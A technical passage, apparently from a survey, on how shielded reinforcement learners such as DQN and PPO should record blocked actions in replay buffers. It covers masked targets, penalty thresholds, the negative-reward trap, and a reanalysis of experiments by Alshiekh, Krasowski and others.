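4. To train, draw a record from the buffer. If the episode ended there, the target is r. If not, the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions allowed in s′.
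5. Move the estimate for the stored action towards the target.

In code, step 4 usually means setting the network's outputs for blocked actions to minus infinity before taking the maximum. In the example, the target for waiting becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the 20 for "jump" no longer has any effect.

Both uses of the mask are necessary. The table shows what a greedy learner does in A when "jump" has a frozen estimate of 20, "wait" is the default substitute, and earlier exploration has covered both allowed actions.

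| Where the program ignores "jump" | Q(A, wait) | Behaviour in A |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 18 | proposes "jump", so the shield waits |
| in the target only | 8.1 | proposes "jump", so the shield waits |
| in action selection only | 18 | waits |
| in both | 8.1 | walks |

In the third row, the learner never proposes a blocked action, but it waits forever because it overestimates the value of what waiting leads to. A frozen value below 10 would not have this effect, since Q(A, wait) would stay below 9, the value of walking.

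A second remedy leaves the learner's proposals unchanged but has the shield replace a blocked action with the allowed action that has the highest estimated value. The ranked lists that Alshiekh and colleagues propose have the same effect if the learner ranks all of its actions by estimated value. It no longer matters that "jump" ranks first, because the shield moves on to the next allowed action.

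This remedy corrects the learner's behaviour but not its targets, so on its own it corresponds to the third row of the table. It may appear to work for a while, because a learner that happens to walk first can learn the correct value of 9 and keep walking. But the first time it waits while exploring, the target for waiting is 18, and from then on "wait" appears to be the best allowed action. The program therefore also needs the masked maximum in the target.

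To select an action, the remedy needs only the current state. The shield can check actions in descending order of their estimates and stop at the first one it allows. The target, however, requires the best allowed action in the next state of every record the learner trains on, which takes much more checking if the program calls the shield again each time. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, the DQN trains on four batches of 64 records after every two steps, an average of 128 records per step. Repeating the safety checks would therefore mean computing 128 lists of allowed actions for each action executed.

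Storing the list avoids nearly all of this work. A learner that masks its action selection has to compute the list for s′ on the next step anyway, so the program only has to keep it. If the shield changes, the program has to compute new lists for the whole buffer, although the rest of each record remains true. If the shield has a memory, like the timer for the water valve, each record must also include the shield's internal state, since the allowed actions depend on it.

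A shield can support a masked target even if it has no time to check every action before acting, because training has no such deadline. If the program can check individual actions, it could compute the missing lists of allowed actions between episodes.

If it cannot, a technique from offline learning may help. Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the maximum to actions that the buffer contains in state s′:

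target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over the a′ for which the buffer has a record of a′ in s′

In environments without randomness, *batch-constrained Q-learning* provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided every next state in the buffer is also the starting state of some record, unless the episode ended there. Under a fixed shield, blocked actions never appear in executed records, so no shield check is needed to exclude "jump" from the policy.

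When the state space is large, the buffer rarely contains the same state twice, so the learner needs a model that predicts which actions are likely in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduces a version for discrete actions and tests it on Atari games, using data from a single policy. This version beat all the earlier algorithms in the comparison, which had done worse than both an ordinary DQN and the policy that collected the data.

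This substitute for the shield's list omits allowed actions that the learner has not tried yet, although those are the ones whose estimates exploration could correct. If the shield becomes stricter, the maximum may also include actions that it now blocks, because they are still in the buffer.

None of these methods teaches the learner that jumping is dangerous. The masked maximum excludes the estimate of 20 but doesn't change it, so the learner would jump if someone removed both the shield and the mask. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, as expected, policies trained without feedback on unsafe actions failed to learn the safety constraints. A designer can lower the estimate itself by storing a fictitious record for the blocked action.

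### When the substitute is not on the action list

A DQN can use an executed record only if the executed action is on its fixed list of actions, and a fallback controller may take an action that isn't on the list. Suppose a car's learner can steer 10 degrees left, straight ahead or 10 degrees right, and the fallback controller steers 3.7 degrees left. The network has no output for 3.7 degrees left, so it has no estimate to update.

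In their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues used a fail-safe controller that chooses from a continuous range even when the learner has a discrete list of actions. Its substitute may therefore not be on the list, so they compared executed records and paired records only for other kinds of shield.

Rounding the executed action to the nearest listed action would make the record false. The outcome of steering 3.7 degrees left would be recorded under "straight ahead", which may be the action the shield blocked. In that case the error is similar to that of storing the proposed action, but rounded records lack the consistent interpretation that makes proposed-action records correct for the shielded problem.

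Discarding the record keeps the buffer accurate but loses information where it may matter most. In some states, the shield may block every action on the list and leave only the fallback. The masked maximum then has no actions to choose from, so the program cannot compute a target for any action that leads to such a state.

One solution is to add a "fallback" action to the action list, which hands control to the fallback controller for one step. The program can store (s, fallback, r, s′) like any other record and include this action in the masked maximum. The network then learns the value of handing over control. These records are accurate as long as the controller always responds to a given state in the same way. Unlike records of ordinary executed actions, they go out of date if the designer changes the controller.

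### A DQN with a growing shield

A recent algorithm combines executed records with a shield that changes during training. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build the shield from data because they assume the designer does not know how the environment behaves. They look for a *probabilistic controlled invariant set*, a set of safe states from each of which the right actions can keep the system inside the set for a given number of steps with high probability. The shield allows an action if the data indicate, with a margin for error, that the action is likely enough to keep the system in the set.

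The algorithm starts with a small set that the designer supplies and then repeats the following steps:

1. The DQN proposes an action. If the shield blocks it, the shield executes an allowed action, and the natural choice for a DQN is the one with the highest Q-value.
2. The program stores the executed action in the replay buffer, with its reward, next state and end-of-episode flag. It also adds the transition to a second dataset for building the next shield.
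3. The DQN trains on a batch from the replay buffer.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the program uses the second dataset to compute a new candidate set.
5. It tests the candidate on freshly collected data, which it never uses to train the DQN. If the candidate passes and contains the old set, it becomes the basis of the new shield.

Hashimoto and colleagues say that storing executed transitions means the network is "trained on the behavior actually induced by the current accepted shield". This is only partly accurate, because the buffer also holds behaviour from earlier shields. In their experiment, the program can revise the shield every 150 steps, and training lasts 10,000 steps with a buffer for 100,000 records, so the program never discards a record. The mixture is harmless because each record accurately describes what happened, whichever shield was in force. That seems a better reason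 for storing executed transitions than the one they give.

Their algorithm may still suffer from the frozen estimates. Substituting the best allowed action solves the problem for action selection, but training uses an ordinary "DQN update step", which does not restrict the maximum in the target to allowed actions. This case is the third row of the table above.

This concern applies to the test environment, a version of MountainCar in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth about −63. A new network typically produces estimates near 0, which is far too optimistic. Experience corrects the estimates for allowed actions, but those for blocked actions change only through generalisation from other states.

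The growing shield may limit the damage. If it later allows an overestimated action, the learner will try the action and correct the estimate, but estimates for actions that stay blocked will not be corrected this way.

The results show no obvious failure. Across 30 runs of 4,000 training steps each, the shielded DQN never entered an unsafe state, whereas the unshielded one avoided unsafe states in only 9 runs. The shielded DQN reached the goal at least once in 28 runs, and the unshielded one in 23. But this is a lenient test, because a learner with inflated estimates could reach the goal once by exploring. The experiment also compares training only with and without the shield, so it cannot show how much a masked target would have helped.

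## Theory: writing an invented outcome for the blocked action

If the agent stores only records of the actions it executes, it never corrects its estimate for a blocked action. A fictitious record for the blocked action corrects that estimate directly, so the agent can learn that jumping is bad without jumping.

The effect of a penalty depends on the next state in the record, as the earlier example with a punishment of −1 showed, so the designer's choice of next state determines how large the penalty must be.

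### Three forms of invented record

Let p be the size of the penalty, a positive number that the program subtracts from the reward. The earlier table instead wrote the penalty as a negative number to add. Let V(s) be the value of the best allowed action in state s. If the blocked action's value is below V(s), a greedy learner with correct values never proposes it.

In the *ending form*, the record gives a reward of −p and marks the episode as over, so the blocked action is worth −p. It ranks below the best allowed action if −p < V(s).

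In the *repeating form*, the reward is −p and the next state is s again, as if the action had only incurred a penalty of p. The target is −p + γV(s), which is below V(s) if p > −(1 − γ)V(s). When V(s) is positive, any penalty meets this condition. The blocked action could also be the one that attains the maximum in the target. Its value would then be −p/(1 − γ), the return from receiving −p at every step forever, which is below V(s) under the same condition.

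The *observed form* keeps the reward and next state that the substitute produced, but subtracts p from the reward. Krasowski and colleagues call this the "adaption penalty". Without the penalty, a blocked action has the average value of its possible substitutes, which cannot exceed V(s). Any p above 0 therefore makes the blocked action's value lower than the best allowed action's.

| Form | Record for blocked action a | Value of a | Ranks below the best allowed action if | "Jump" in A with p = 1 |
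|---|---|---|---|---|
| ending | (s, a, −p), episode over | −p | −p < V(s) | −1 |
| repeating | (s, a, −p, s) | −p + γV(s) | p > −(1 − γ)V(s) | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |
| observed | (s, a, r − p, s′) | average value of the substitutes, minus p | p > 0 | 7.1 if the substitute is "wait", 8 if it is "walk" |

The figure of 7.1 appears twice because waiting leaves the learner in A with a reward of 0, so the repeating record and the observed record are identical in that case.

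These conditions concern only the best allowed action. With p = 0.5 and "walk" as the substitute, the observed form gives "jump" a value of 8.5, below the 9 for walking but above the 8.1 for waiting. This ranking doesn't affect a greedy learner until a stricter shield also blocks "walk".

The repeating form is sometimes true. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) study systems that reject a forbidden action and execute nothing in its place, so the learner sees a reward of 0 and the same state again. The forbidden action is then worth γV(s). With γ between 0.99 and 0.999, the range they cite for deep learners, this is 0.1% to 1% below the value of the best action. They argue that a DQN needs many records to learn such a small difference. Until the learner has found its first reward, there may be no difference, because every correct target is still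 zero.

### When the penalty looks like a way out

If every step in the example instead gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds no reward, walking in B is worth −1. Walking in A is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. Waiting in A is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71, which is lower because the learner can improve its return only by finishing sooner.

A record that ends the episode makes the blocked action look like a faster way to finish. With a penalty of p = 1, "jump" is worth −1 and walking is worth −1.9, so the learner prefers the blocked action. If the shield executes "walk" instead, the learner still reaches the goal as fast as possible, but it triggers the shield every time it passes through A. If the shield executes "wait", the learner stays in A forever and receives a reward of −1 per step, for a return of −10.

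The false value also spreads through unmasked targets, just as a frozen estimate does. With p = 0.5, the estimate for "wait" becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.45, so a learner that masks only its action selection would wait forever.

Avoiding this negative-reward trap in state A requires p above 1.9 in the ending form and above 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 in the repeating form. The gap widens in longer tasks. In the MountainCar task described earlier, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth about −63, so p must be above 63 in the ending form and above 0.63 in the repeating form.

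A designer rarely knows V(s) in advance, but V(s) cannot be lower than r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward for an ordinary step. A penalty above −r_min/(1 − γ) is therefore always enough in the ending form, as is a penalty above −r_min in the repeating form. In the variant, these thresholds are 10 and 1. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* uses the same lower bound, adjusted for the scale of the rewards, as the target value for actions far outside the feasible range. If the minimum reward is unknown, the method uses the lowest reward in the dataset.

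Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a related threshold for a learner without a shield. In their version, an unsafe state is one that the learner can never leave and that costs C on every step, so it is worth −C/(1 − γ). They prove that every unsafe action ranks below every safe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here r_max is the highest possible reward, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the disaster it causes. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the learner collects rewards in the meantime and discounting shrinks the penalty. With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 2.7 if the delay can last 100 steps. An invented record applies the penalty as soon as the shield blocks the action, so H is 0 and the formula reduces to C > −r_min, the safe choice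 given above. In this example, C then only has to exceed 1.

The trap can arise in real applications because rewards that are never positive are common. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019) train a variant of DQN to choose manoeuvres for a simulated car. When their safety check blocks an action, the program stores it in the ending form, with the reward for a collision and no next state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the ordinary reward has three parts, each between −1 and 0, for speed, lane position and distance to the car ahead. Even if the program adds these parts, no state can be worth less than −30, so a collision reward of −30 or lower avoids the trap in every state.

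A much milder collision reward would probably fail in the states where the shield matters most. The distance part of the reward turns negative when the car gets too close to the one in front, which is also when the safety check is likely to intervene. A mild penalty might be enough in a typical state, where the trained learner's average reward of about −0.025 per decision corresponds to a value of about −0.25.

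Alshiekh and colleagues require only that the punishment for a blocked action be negative. In this variant, that is not enough for the ending or the repeating form, or for a record that keeps the substitute's next state but replaces its reward with the punishment. In the last case, if the shield executes "walk" and the program replaces the reward of −1 with −0.5, "jump" gets a value of −0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.4, again better than walking. Subtracting the penalty from the observed reward avoids this, because the blocked action then always gets a lower value than its substitute.

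### Why store both records

An ending or repeating record discards everything the environment returned on that step, and an observed record stores it under the blocked action. Paired records also give the learner this information under the executed action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends updating the value estimates from the executed action and "not only the proposed unsafe action".

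The invented record in each pair can lower the estimate for the blocked action, which executed records don't do. In the original example, the learner's estimate for "jump" started at 20, and the learner waited forever because no record ever lowered it. With paired records in the ending form and p = 1, a single update with step size 1 moves this estimate from 20 to −1. The estimate for "wait" may already have risen to 18, but with "jump" now at −1, each further wait multiplies it by 0.9. After seven waits it is below 9, the value that exploration has found for walking.

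The repeating form corrects the estimate for "jump" more slowly here because its target includes that same estimate. The first target is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, and the estimate takes five updates to fall below 9, even if the inflated estimate for "wait" has no effect. A masked maximum in the target removes this delay.

The penalty must go only into the record for the blocked action. If the program subtracts p from the reward before it writes both records, the substitute action is penalized too. With p = 1, walking in A would then have a value of 9 in records where the learner chose it and 8 in records where the shield imposed it.

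Seurin and colleagues lower the forbidden action's estimate without inventing an outcome, by adding a second term, the *frontier loss*, to the training loss. This term is zero if the forbidden action's estimate is at least a fixed margin below the estimates for all valid actions, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. They use a margin of 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1. Because the term compares estimates with one another, it has no threshold that depends on V(s) and so avoids the negative-reward trap.

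The frontier loss requires a list of valid actions for each state. Seurin and colleagues train a second network to predict the valid actions from past rejections, but a shield that can check every action could provide the list directly. Another possible drawback is that training can also reduce this loss by raising the estimate for the worst valid action, unless the program holds that estimate fixed.

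### How much of the training data is invented

Paired records add one entry to the buffer for every intervention. At an intervention rate of 30%, 100 steps produce 100 executed records and 30 invented ones, so invented records make up 30/130, or 23%, of the buffer. This share cannot exceed half, even if the shield intervenes at every step. The extra entries also reduce the number of steps the buffer can hold. At this rate, a buffer for 1,000,000 records would cover about 770,000 steps instead of 1,000,000.

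Some designs also add invented outcomes for blocked actions the learner didn't propose. The "informed shield" in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* sends a negative reward for every blocked action in each state the learner enters. If a program stored all of these as records and the shield blocked two actions in a typical state, two-thirds of the buffer would be invented. But the learner would also learn about blocked actions it had never tried.

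The proportion of invented records in the training batches can also differ from their proportion in the buffer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) keep penalised records in a separate "collision buffer" and draw equally from it and the buffer of safe records. If the collision buffer held only blocked actions, half of every training batch would be invented, whatever the intervention rate. At a rate of 1%, the program would draw each invented record 100 times as often as each real one.

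*Prioritised replay* can unintentionally produce a similar imbalance. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) proposed drawing a record more often if the learner's estimate was far from the target when it last trained on that record. In one version, the probability of drawing a record is proportional to the size of this error raised to a power, which they set to 0.6 for Atari games. New records start at the highest priority, so the learner sees each at least once.

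A large penalty produces a large error. If every estimate starts at zero and p = 100, the first ending record for "jump" has an error of 100, while the record of walking in B and reaching the goal has an error of 10. The program would draw the invented record about four times as often as the goal record, and about 16 times as often as a record with an error of 1. This imbalance fades once the estimate for "jump" reaches −100. But Schaul and colleagues point out that errors shrink slowly in a neural network, so the program keeps drawing records that begin with high errors. If the network cannot fit the sharp drop in value at the edge of the blocked region, the errors there may never go away.

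Two methods from Schaul and colleagues would help. Their rank-based version uses only the order of the errors, so the largest error in the buffer gets the same priority whether it is 100 or 11. They also scale down the updates from records that the program draws too often, strengthening this correction until it is complete at the end of training.

A third technique from those experiments, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 for stability, could do harm because it would turn a penalty of 100 into a penalty of 1. In the variant where every step gives a reward of −1, an ending record would then fall back into the negative-reward trap, whereas a repeating record would still work. Clipping the error instead of the reward limits how far a single update can move the estimate but leaves the target at −100.

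Nageshrao and colleagues found that their two buffers gave a marginally better policy than prioritised replay, and they suggest that the clear separation of safe and unsafe records may be the reason. A separate buffer also slows forgetting. Once the learner stops proposing "jump", no new invented records for it arrive, and a shared buffer eventually discards the old ones. The network's estimate can then drift upwards until the learner proposes "jump" again. Seurin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar cycle, in which deep learners periodically return to dangerous states after forgetting them. A buffer reserved for blocked actions fills more slowly, so it keeps the old records for longer.

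### Penalties that become false

Unlike an executed record, an invented one can become false when the shield changes. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the shield changes repeatedly during training. Suppose an early shield blocks a shortcut in A that is really worth 12, and the program stores ending records for the shortcut with p = 100. A later shield allows it. If the buffer holds nine old records for every new one, the estimate settles near 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 12 = −88.8.

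Outdated proposed-action records err in the opposite direction, making an action look better than it is. That error is more dangerous, but the learner discovers it by trying the action. The learner tries an action that looks terrible only when it explores at random. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that a shield with errors can discard safe actions that are optimal. Correcting the shield fixes this mistake if the shield only masks actions, but if the program has also stored penalties, the mistake remains in the buffer and in the network.

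Making the shield stricter also causes trouble. If it starts to block "wait" in A, the buffer still contains real records of waiting there, which are true of the original problem. The estimate for "wait" then settles between the value from those records and the invented value. The thresholds derived above no longer guarantee anything, because they assume every record for a blocked action is invented.

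A program can handle both changes by marking invented records and adding the penalty only during training. Similarly, the program by Thomas and colleagues checks whether a record's next state is unsafe when it computes the target, and it recalculates C as it observes new rewards, so no stored penalty goes out of date. A shielded learner could use the current shield to drop invented records for actions that are now allowed and ignore real records for actions that are now blocked. The network would still need some new experience to unlearn the old penalties.

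### Does a penalty change the best policy?

In a table with a fixed shield, a penalty that exceeds its threshold in every state does not change the task the learner ends up solving, even though it alters the reward. Each blocked action is then worth less than the best allowed action, so it never determines the maximum in a target, and the same allowed action has the highest value as under a masked maximum. A penalty of 1,000,000 therefore gives the same policy as one just above the threshold.

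In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a comparable result for systems without a shield, where the penalty applies to real failures. For the deterministic systems they study, any penalty at or above some finite threshold makes the optimal behaviour both safe and optimal for the original task with its safety constraint.

The argument depends on the maximum in the Q-learning target, so it does not apply to SARSA. A SARSA learner that explores on 10% of its steps proposes "jump" about once per 30 visits to A. With an ending record and p = 100, these proposals lower the value of A by more than 3, so the learner may take a longer route to avoid states where the shield blocks many actions, even though the shield would have kept it safe there.

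A neural network also weakens the argument for Q-learning. Suppose a state C looks enough like A that the network gives the same estimate for "jump" in both. In C the shield allows the jump, which is worth 12, while walking is worth 9. If the buffer holds nine real records of jumping in C for each ending record from A, the best fit is their average, 0.9 × 12 − 0.1p. With p = 100 the estimate is 0.8, so the learner walks in C, gives up 3, and stops collecting the real records that could raise the estimate. With p = 1 the estimate is 10.7, so the learner correctly jumps in C, but it also keeps proposing "jump" in A, where walking is worth 9.

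The network cannot tell the two states apart, so no penalty gives the right answer in both, and a better description of the state would help more than a better penalty. When the network can separate the states, but only imperfectly, the size of p matters more. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. For a DQN, a sufficient penalty has to include a margin for the network's errors. In the observed form, p = 0.01 is enough in a table, but it cannot reliably separate two actions if the network's estimates are typically off by 0.5.

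## Experiments that compare stored records while the shield stays on

If the shield is fixed and stays on, a tabular learner given enough training should reach an equally good policy from proposed-action records, paired records with a sufficient penalty, or executed records with a masked maximum. But training runs are finite and neural networks generalise between states, so the choice could still affect how fast a learner improves and whether it gets stuck. Alshiekh and colleagues compared some of the options in a tabular learner, and Krasowski and colleagues compared all four kinds of record in learners with neural networks.

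### One or three proposals in a grid world

Alshiekh and colleagues used tabular Q-learning to steer a robot through a grid. The robot has to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. It receives a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking the safety rule, which can happen only without a shield.

One experiment in a 9×9 grid compared a shielded learner with two unshielded learners, one of which received a large penalty for unsafe actions. The shielded learner submitted three ranked proposals and received a penalty for those that the shield corrected. It tended to learn faster than the others and reached the maximum reward, which the unshielded learner with the large penalty never did. This shows that a learner can reach the maximum reward while receiving penalties for corrected actions, but the experiment cannot show which record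 is best because it tested only one shielded setting.

The second test used a 15×9 grid where an opponent circles the centre and the robot has two regions to visit. It had four shielded settings, with one or three proposals and with or without a penalty. In all four, a blocked step yields an executed record plus another record for each refused proposal, so no setting used executed records alone. The additional records are proposed-action records in the settings without a penalty and fictitious records in the settings with one. Alshiekh and colleagues note in the longer version of their paper that a blocked step updates at least two estimates with one proposal, and up to four with three.

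Over 100 episodes, only the learner with three proposals and no penalty found the optimal path. The other three shielded learners settled on longer paths.

This is surprising, because a sufficient penalty should not change which allowed action looks best to an exact learner. One possible cause is the next state the program uses in the punished update, which Alshiekh and colleagues do not specify. But it probably makes no difference here. They report that only unshielded learners had negative rewards in the grid worlds. If finishing the tour is the only source of reward under the shield, every allowed action is worth at least 0, and any punishment puts a blocked action below the best allowed one, whichever next state the update uses. The next state could matter if each step also had a small negative reward, since a mild punishment might then look better than continuing the tour. The optimal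 path earned a higher average reward than the others, so path length affected the score, but the paper does not explain how.

The penalty also cannot be the whole explanation, because the learner with one proposal and no penalty missed the optimal path too. The number of proposals affects which moves the robot makes as well as what is recorded. The robot can move in four directions, so if the shield rejects all three proposals, only one move is left. With three proposals, the shield therefore always executes the allowed move that the learner ranks highest, as a masked learner would. With one proposal, if the shield rejects it, the shield executes an arbitrary safe move, fixed in advance, which may lead away from the goal.

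Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) object that existing shields choose a substitute at random or from a fixed fallback, ignoring how the choice affects later rewards. Their shield for grid worlds simulates safe continuations and uses them to update the Q-values locally. They report better performance with the same safety guarantee. A better substitute could explain why three proposals did better than one, but not why the penalty made a difference with three proposals, since the robot executes its highest-ranked allowed move with or without the penalty.

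A possible reason is that rewards spread faster through the table without the penalty. Suppose the step size is 0.1, all estimates start at 0, and two allowed moves in some state both have a target of 9. The learner twice ranks the same blocked move first, but exploration changes the rest of its ranking, so the shield executes each allowed move once. Each allowed move now has an estimate of 0.9. The blocked move has received both updates, so its estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × (9 − 0.9) = 1.71. Targets for earlier states use the highest estimate, so they rise sooner than they would from the allowed moves alone. A penalty removes this boost. A fixed substitute also removes it, because the substitute receives every update that the blocked move receives.

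This would fit all four results, but chance could also have produced them. Alshiekh and colleagues plot one curve for each setting and give no measure of spread. If the settings made no difference and each learner had a one-in-four chance of finding the optimal path within 100 episodes, there would be a 42% chance that exactly one of the four found it. The result is therefore weak evidence against penalties.

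Their water tank experiment also suggests that 100 episodes may have been too few. In that experiment, Q-learning and SARSA trained for 1,000 episodes with one proposal and no penalty, a setting that failed in the 15×9 grid. Both reached an optimal policy and learned considerably faster than their unshielded counterparts. The task is different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A driving DQN without a rival record

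Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a DQN to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block. The car moves 3 pixels per step in a 480×480-pixel area and turns at most 7.5 degrees at a time. The network estimates a value for each of eight directions from the car's position and heading. The learner explores by choosing actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimates. It receives a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each step the wrong way. A crash also incurs a penalty and restarts the car.

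One experiment compared a learner without a shield to one that made a single proposal and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. Over about 150 episodes, the shielded learner improved faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end. So a DQN can learn well while crediting blocked actions with the substitute's reward. The experiment did not test whether it would learn better with a penalty or with executed records alone. The faster learning may have nothing to do with the records, since a car that never crashes never has an episode cut short by a restart.

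The longer version of the paper includes a second DQN, which plays the Atari game Seaquest from screen images. The player controls a submarine that collects divers and has limited oxygen. The shield makes the submarine surface before the oxygen runs out, and prevents it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. Alshiekh and colleagues treated the learner as a black box and changed only the actions that broke these rules. A standard DQN used this way would store its own proposals, so this was probably a test of proposed-action records. The shielded learner performed as well as the unshielded one and never broke the rules, but the experiment again included no run with another kind of record.

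### Four records and five algorithms

Krasowski and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on two control tasks. The learner has to balance an inverted pendulum in one, and in the other it has to keep a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. For each task they computed a set of states from which a safe action is always available, and every shield they tested keeps the system inside this set.

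They trained five learners:

- DQN, with discrete actions
- TD3 and SAC, two off-policy actor-critic methods with continuous actions
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), in one version with discrete actions and one with continuous actions

PPO adjusts its action probabilities directly. It is on-policy, which means its updates assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data.

Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. The shield chose substitutes in two main ways. *Random replacement* drew uniformly from the safe actions, and *projection* picked the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. The fictitious records used the observed form, with a constant penalty subtracted from the real reward. The training curves leave out the penalty, so learners that received it do not look worse just because it was subtracted.

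On the quadrotor, fictitious records gave the highest average reward and the lowest average intervention rate across the five learners under both substitution rules. Executed and paired records reduced performance under random replacement and seemed to help only under projection. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible and storing executed records only for off-policy methods.

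The results for the individual learners do not support the conclusion that a DQN should not store executed actions, though the averages alone might suggest it. The table shows the mean reward on the quadrotor after training, under random replacement and with the shield still on. Values closer to 0 are better. The last column is the plain average of the other five.

| Record | DQN | TD3 | SAC | PPO, discrete | PPO, continuous | Average |
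|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| executed | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| proposed-action | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| fictitious | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| paired | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.36 | −0.24 |

Executed records score 0.09 lower than fictitious ones on average, and the two versions of PPO account for the whole gap. Across DQN, TD3 and SAC alone, all four records average between −0.13 and −0.15, and executed records score slightly higher than fictitious ones. PPO strongly affects the overall average because it makes up two of the five learners and its scores vary far more with the record than the others' do. Discrete PPO's scores differ by up to 0.31 between records, compared with 0.02 for DQN.

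Under projection, the average hides a difference between the off-policy learners and PPO. For the three off-policy learners, executed, fictitious and paired records all average −0.15, and proposed-action records are worse at −0.18. For both versions of PPO, executed records are the worst of the four. Krasowski and colleagues saw a benefit from executed records under projection in the averaged training curves, but after training it is visible only in the off-policy learners.

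### Why executed records hurt PPO

With random replacement, discrete PPO scored −0.42 when trained on executed actions and −0.13 when trained on proposed actions. The shield intervened on 82% of steps with executed-action records, so most of the actions the agent took were random substitutes. With proposed-action records, it intervened on 2%.

Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the stored actions and the policy. A random substitute is often an action the policy was unlikely to choose. They suggest that projection does less damage because it changes the proposed action less.

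The running example shows how such a mismatch can increase the number of interventions. Suppose that in state A the policy proposes "jump" with probability 40%, and "walk" and "wait" with 30% each. The learner proposes "jump", the shield executes "wait", and the program stores "wait". If waiting turns out worse than expected, PPO reduces its probability, perhaps to 20%. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if the other two keep their proportions, "jump" rises from 40% to about 46%. The learner is now more likely to propose the blocked action, and no record will ever directly lower that action's probability. Storing the proposed action would have reduced the probability of "jump" instead.

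Paired records combine a penalised record for the blocked action with a record of the executed action, which PPO did not choose. With paired records, discrete PPO scored −0.38, far closer to its result with executed records than to the −0.11 it scored with fictitious ones. The executed record seems to cause most of the harm for PPO. This argument does not apply to Q-learning, which can update on an action it did not choose.

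### What the DQN results can tell us

The DQN's results on the quadrotor cover a narrow range. Intervention rates after training are in brackets.

| Record | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| executed | −0.07 (1%) | −0.06 (0%) |
| proposed-action | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) |
| fictitious | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| paired | −0.07 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |

Under random replacement, proposed-action records rank first, but the lead is small, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Krasowski and colleagues report means over 30 episodes, with standard deviations of up to 0.03 for these four results. If the episodes come from ten trained networks and most of the variation is between networks, each mean is uncertain by about 0.03/√10, or 0.01.

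The choice of record made even less difference on the pendulum. Every DQN variant scored −0.07, including the one with no shield, except random replacement with fictitious records, which scored −0.09. Fictitious records therefore had the worst DQN result on the pendulum despite having the best average on the quadrotor, but the difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.07. The task seems too easy to show whether one record is better than another.

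On the quadrotor, projection with proposed-action records has the lowest reward in the table and by far the highest intervention rate. Its standard deviations are also large, at 0.06 for the reward and 24 percentage points for the intervention rate. Because an intervention rate cannot be negative, a standard deviation of twice the mean suggests a few bad cases among many good ones. For example, if the shield intervened on 60% of steps for two networks out of ten and never for the other eight, the mean would be 12% and the standard deviation 24 points. On this reading, proposed-action records usually work under projection but occasionally produce a network that relies heavily on the shield. Ten seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens.

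In theory, this problem should be more likely under projection than under random replacement. When the records store the proposed action, a blocked action's value is the average value of its possible substitutes. Under random replacement, some of those substitutes are poor, so the learner has a reason to stop proposing the blocked action. Projection substitutes the nearest safe action. When that is also the best safe action, the blocked action has the same value, and small errors in the network's estimates determine which of the two the learner proposes.

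Projection also has a practical drawback that could make such a habit harmful. Krasowski and colleagues observed that executing an action at the edge of the safe set often leaves fewer safe actions on the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore leave the quadrotor with very little room to manoeuvre. In their tests, the DQN avoided this problem with either a penalty or an executed record, and its intervention rate after training rounded to zero.

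Executed records did better than the problem of frozen estimates might suggest. Krasowski and colleagues describe the masked maximum only for learners that choose from a list of allowed actions, so their DQN presumably used the ordinary target with executed records. Even so, the shield intervened on at most 1% of steps after training.

The quadrotor may be an easy case, though. Krasowski and colleagues give a reward formula for it that is always positive, so a new network's estimates, which tend to be near 0, would be too low to do any harm. But the rewards they report are all negative, so they must have used a different scale at some point. If they trained on that scale, the estimates would have been too high.

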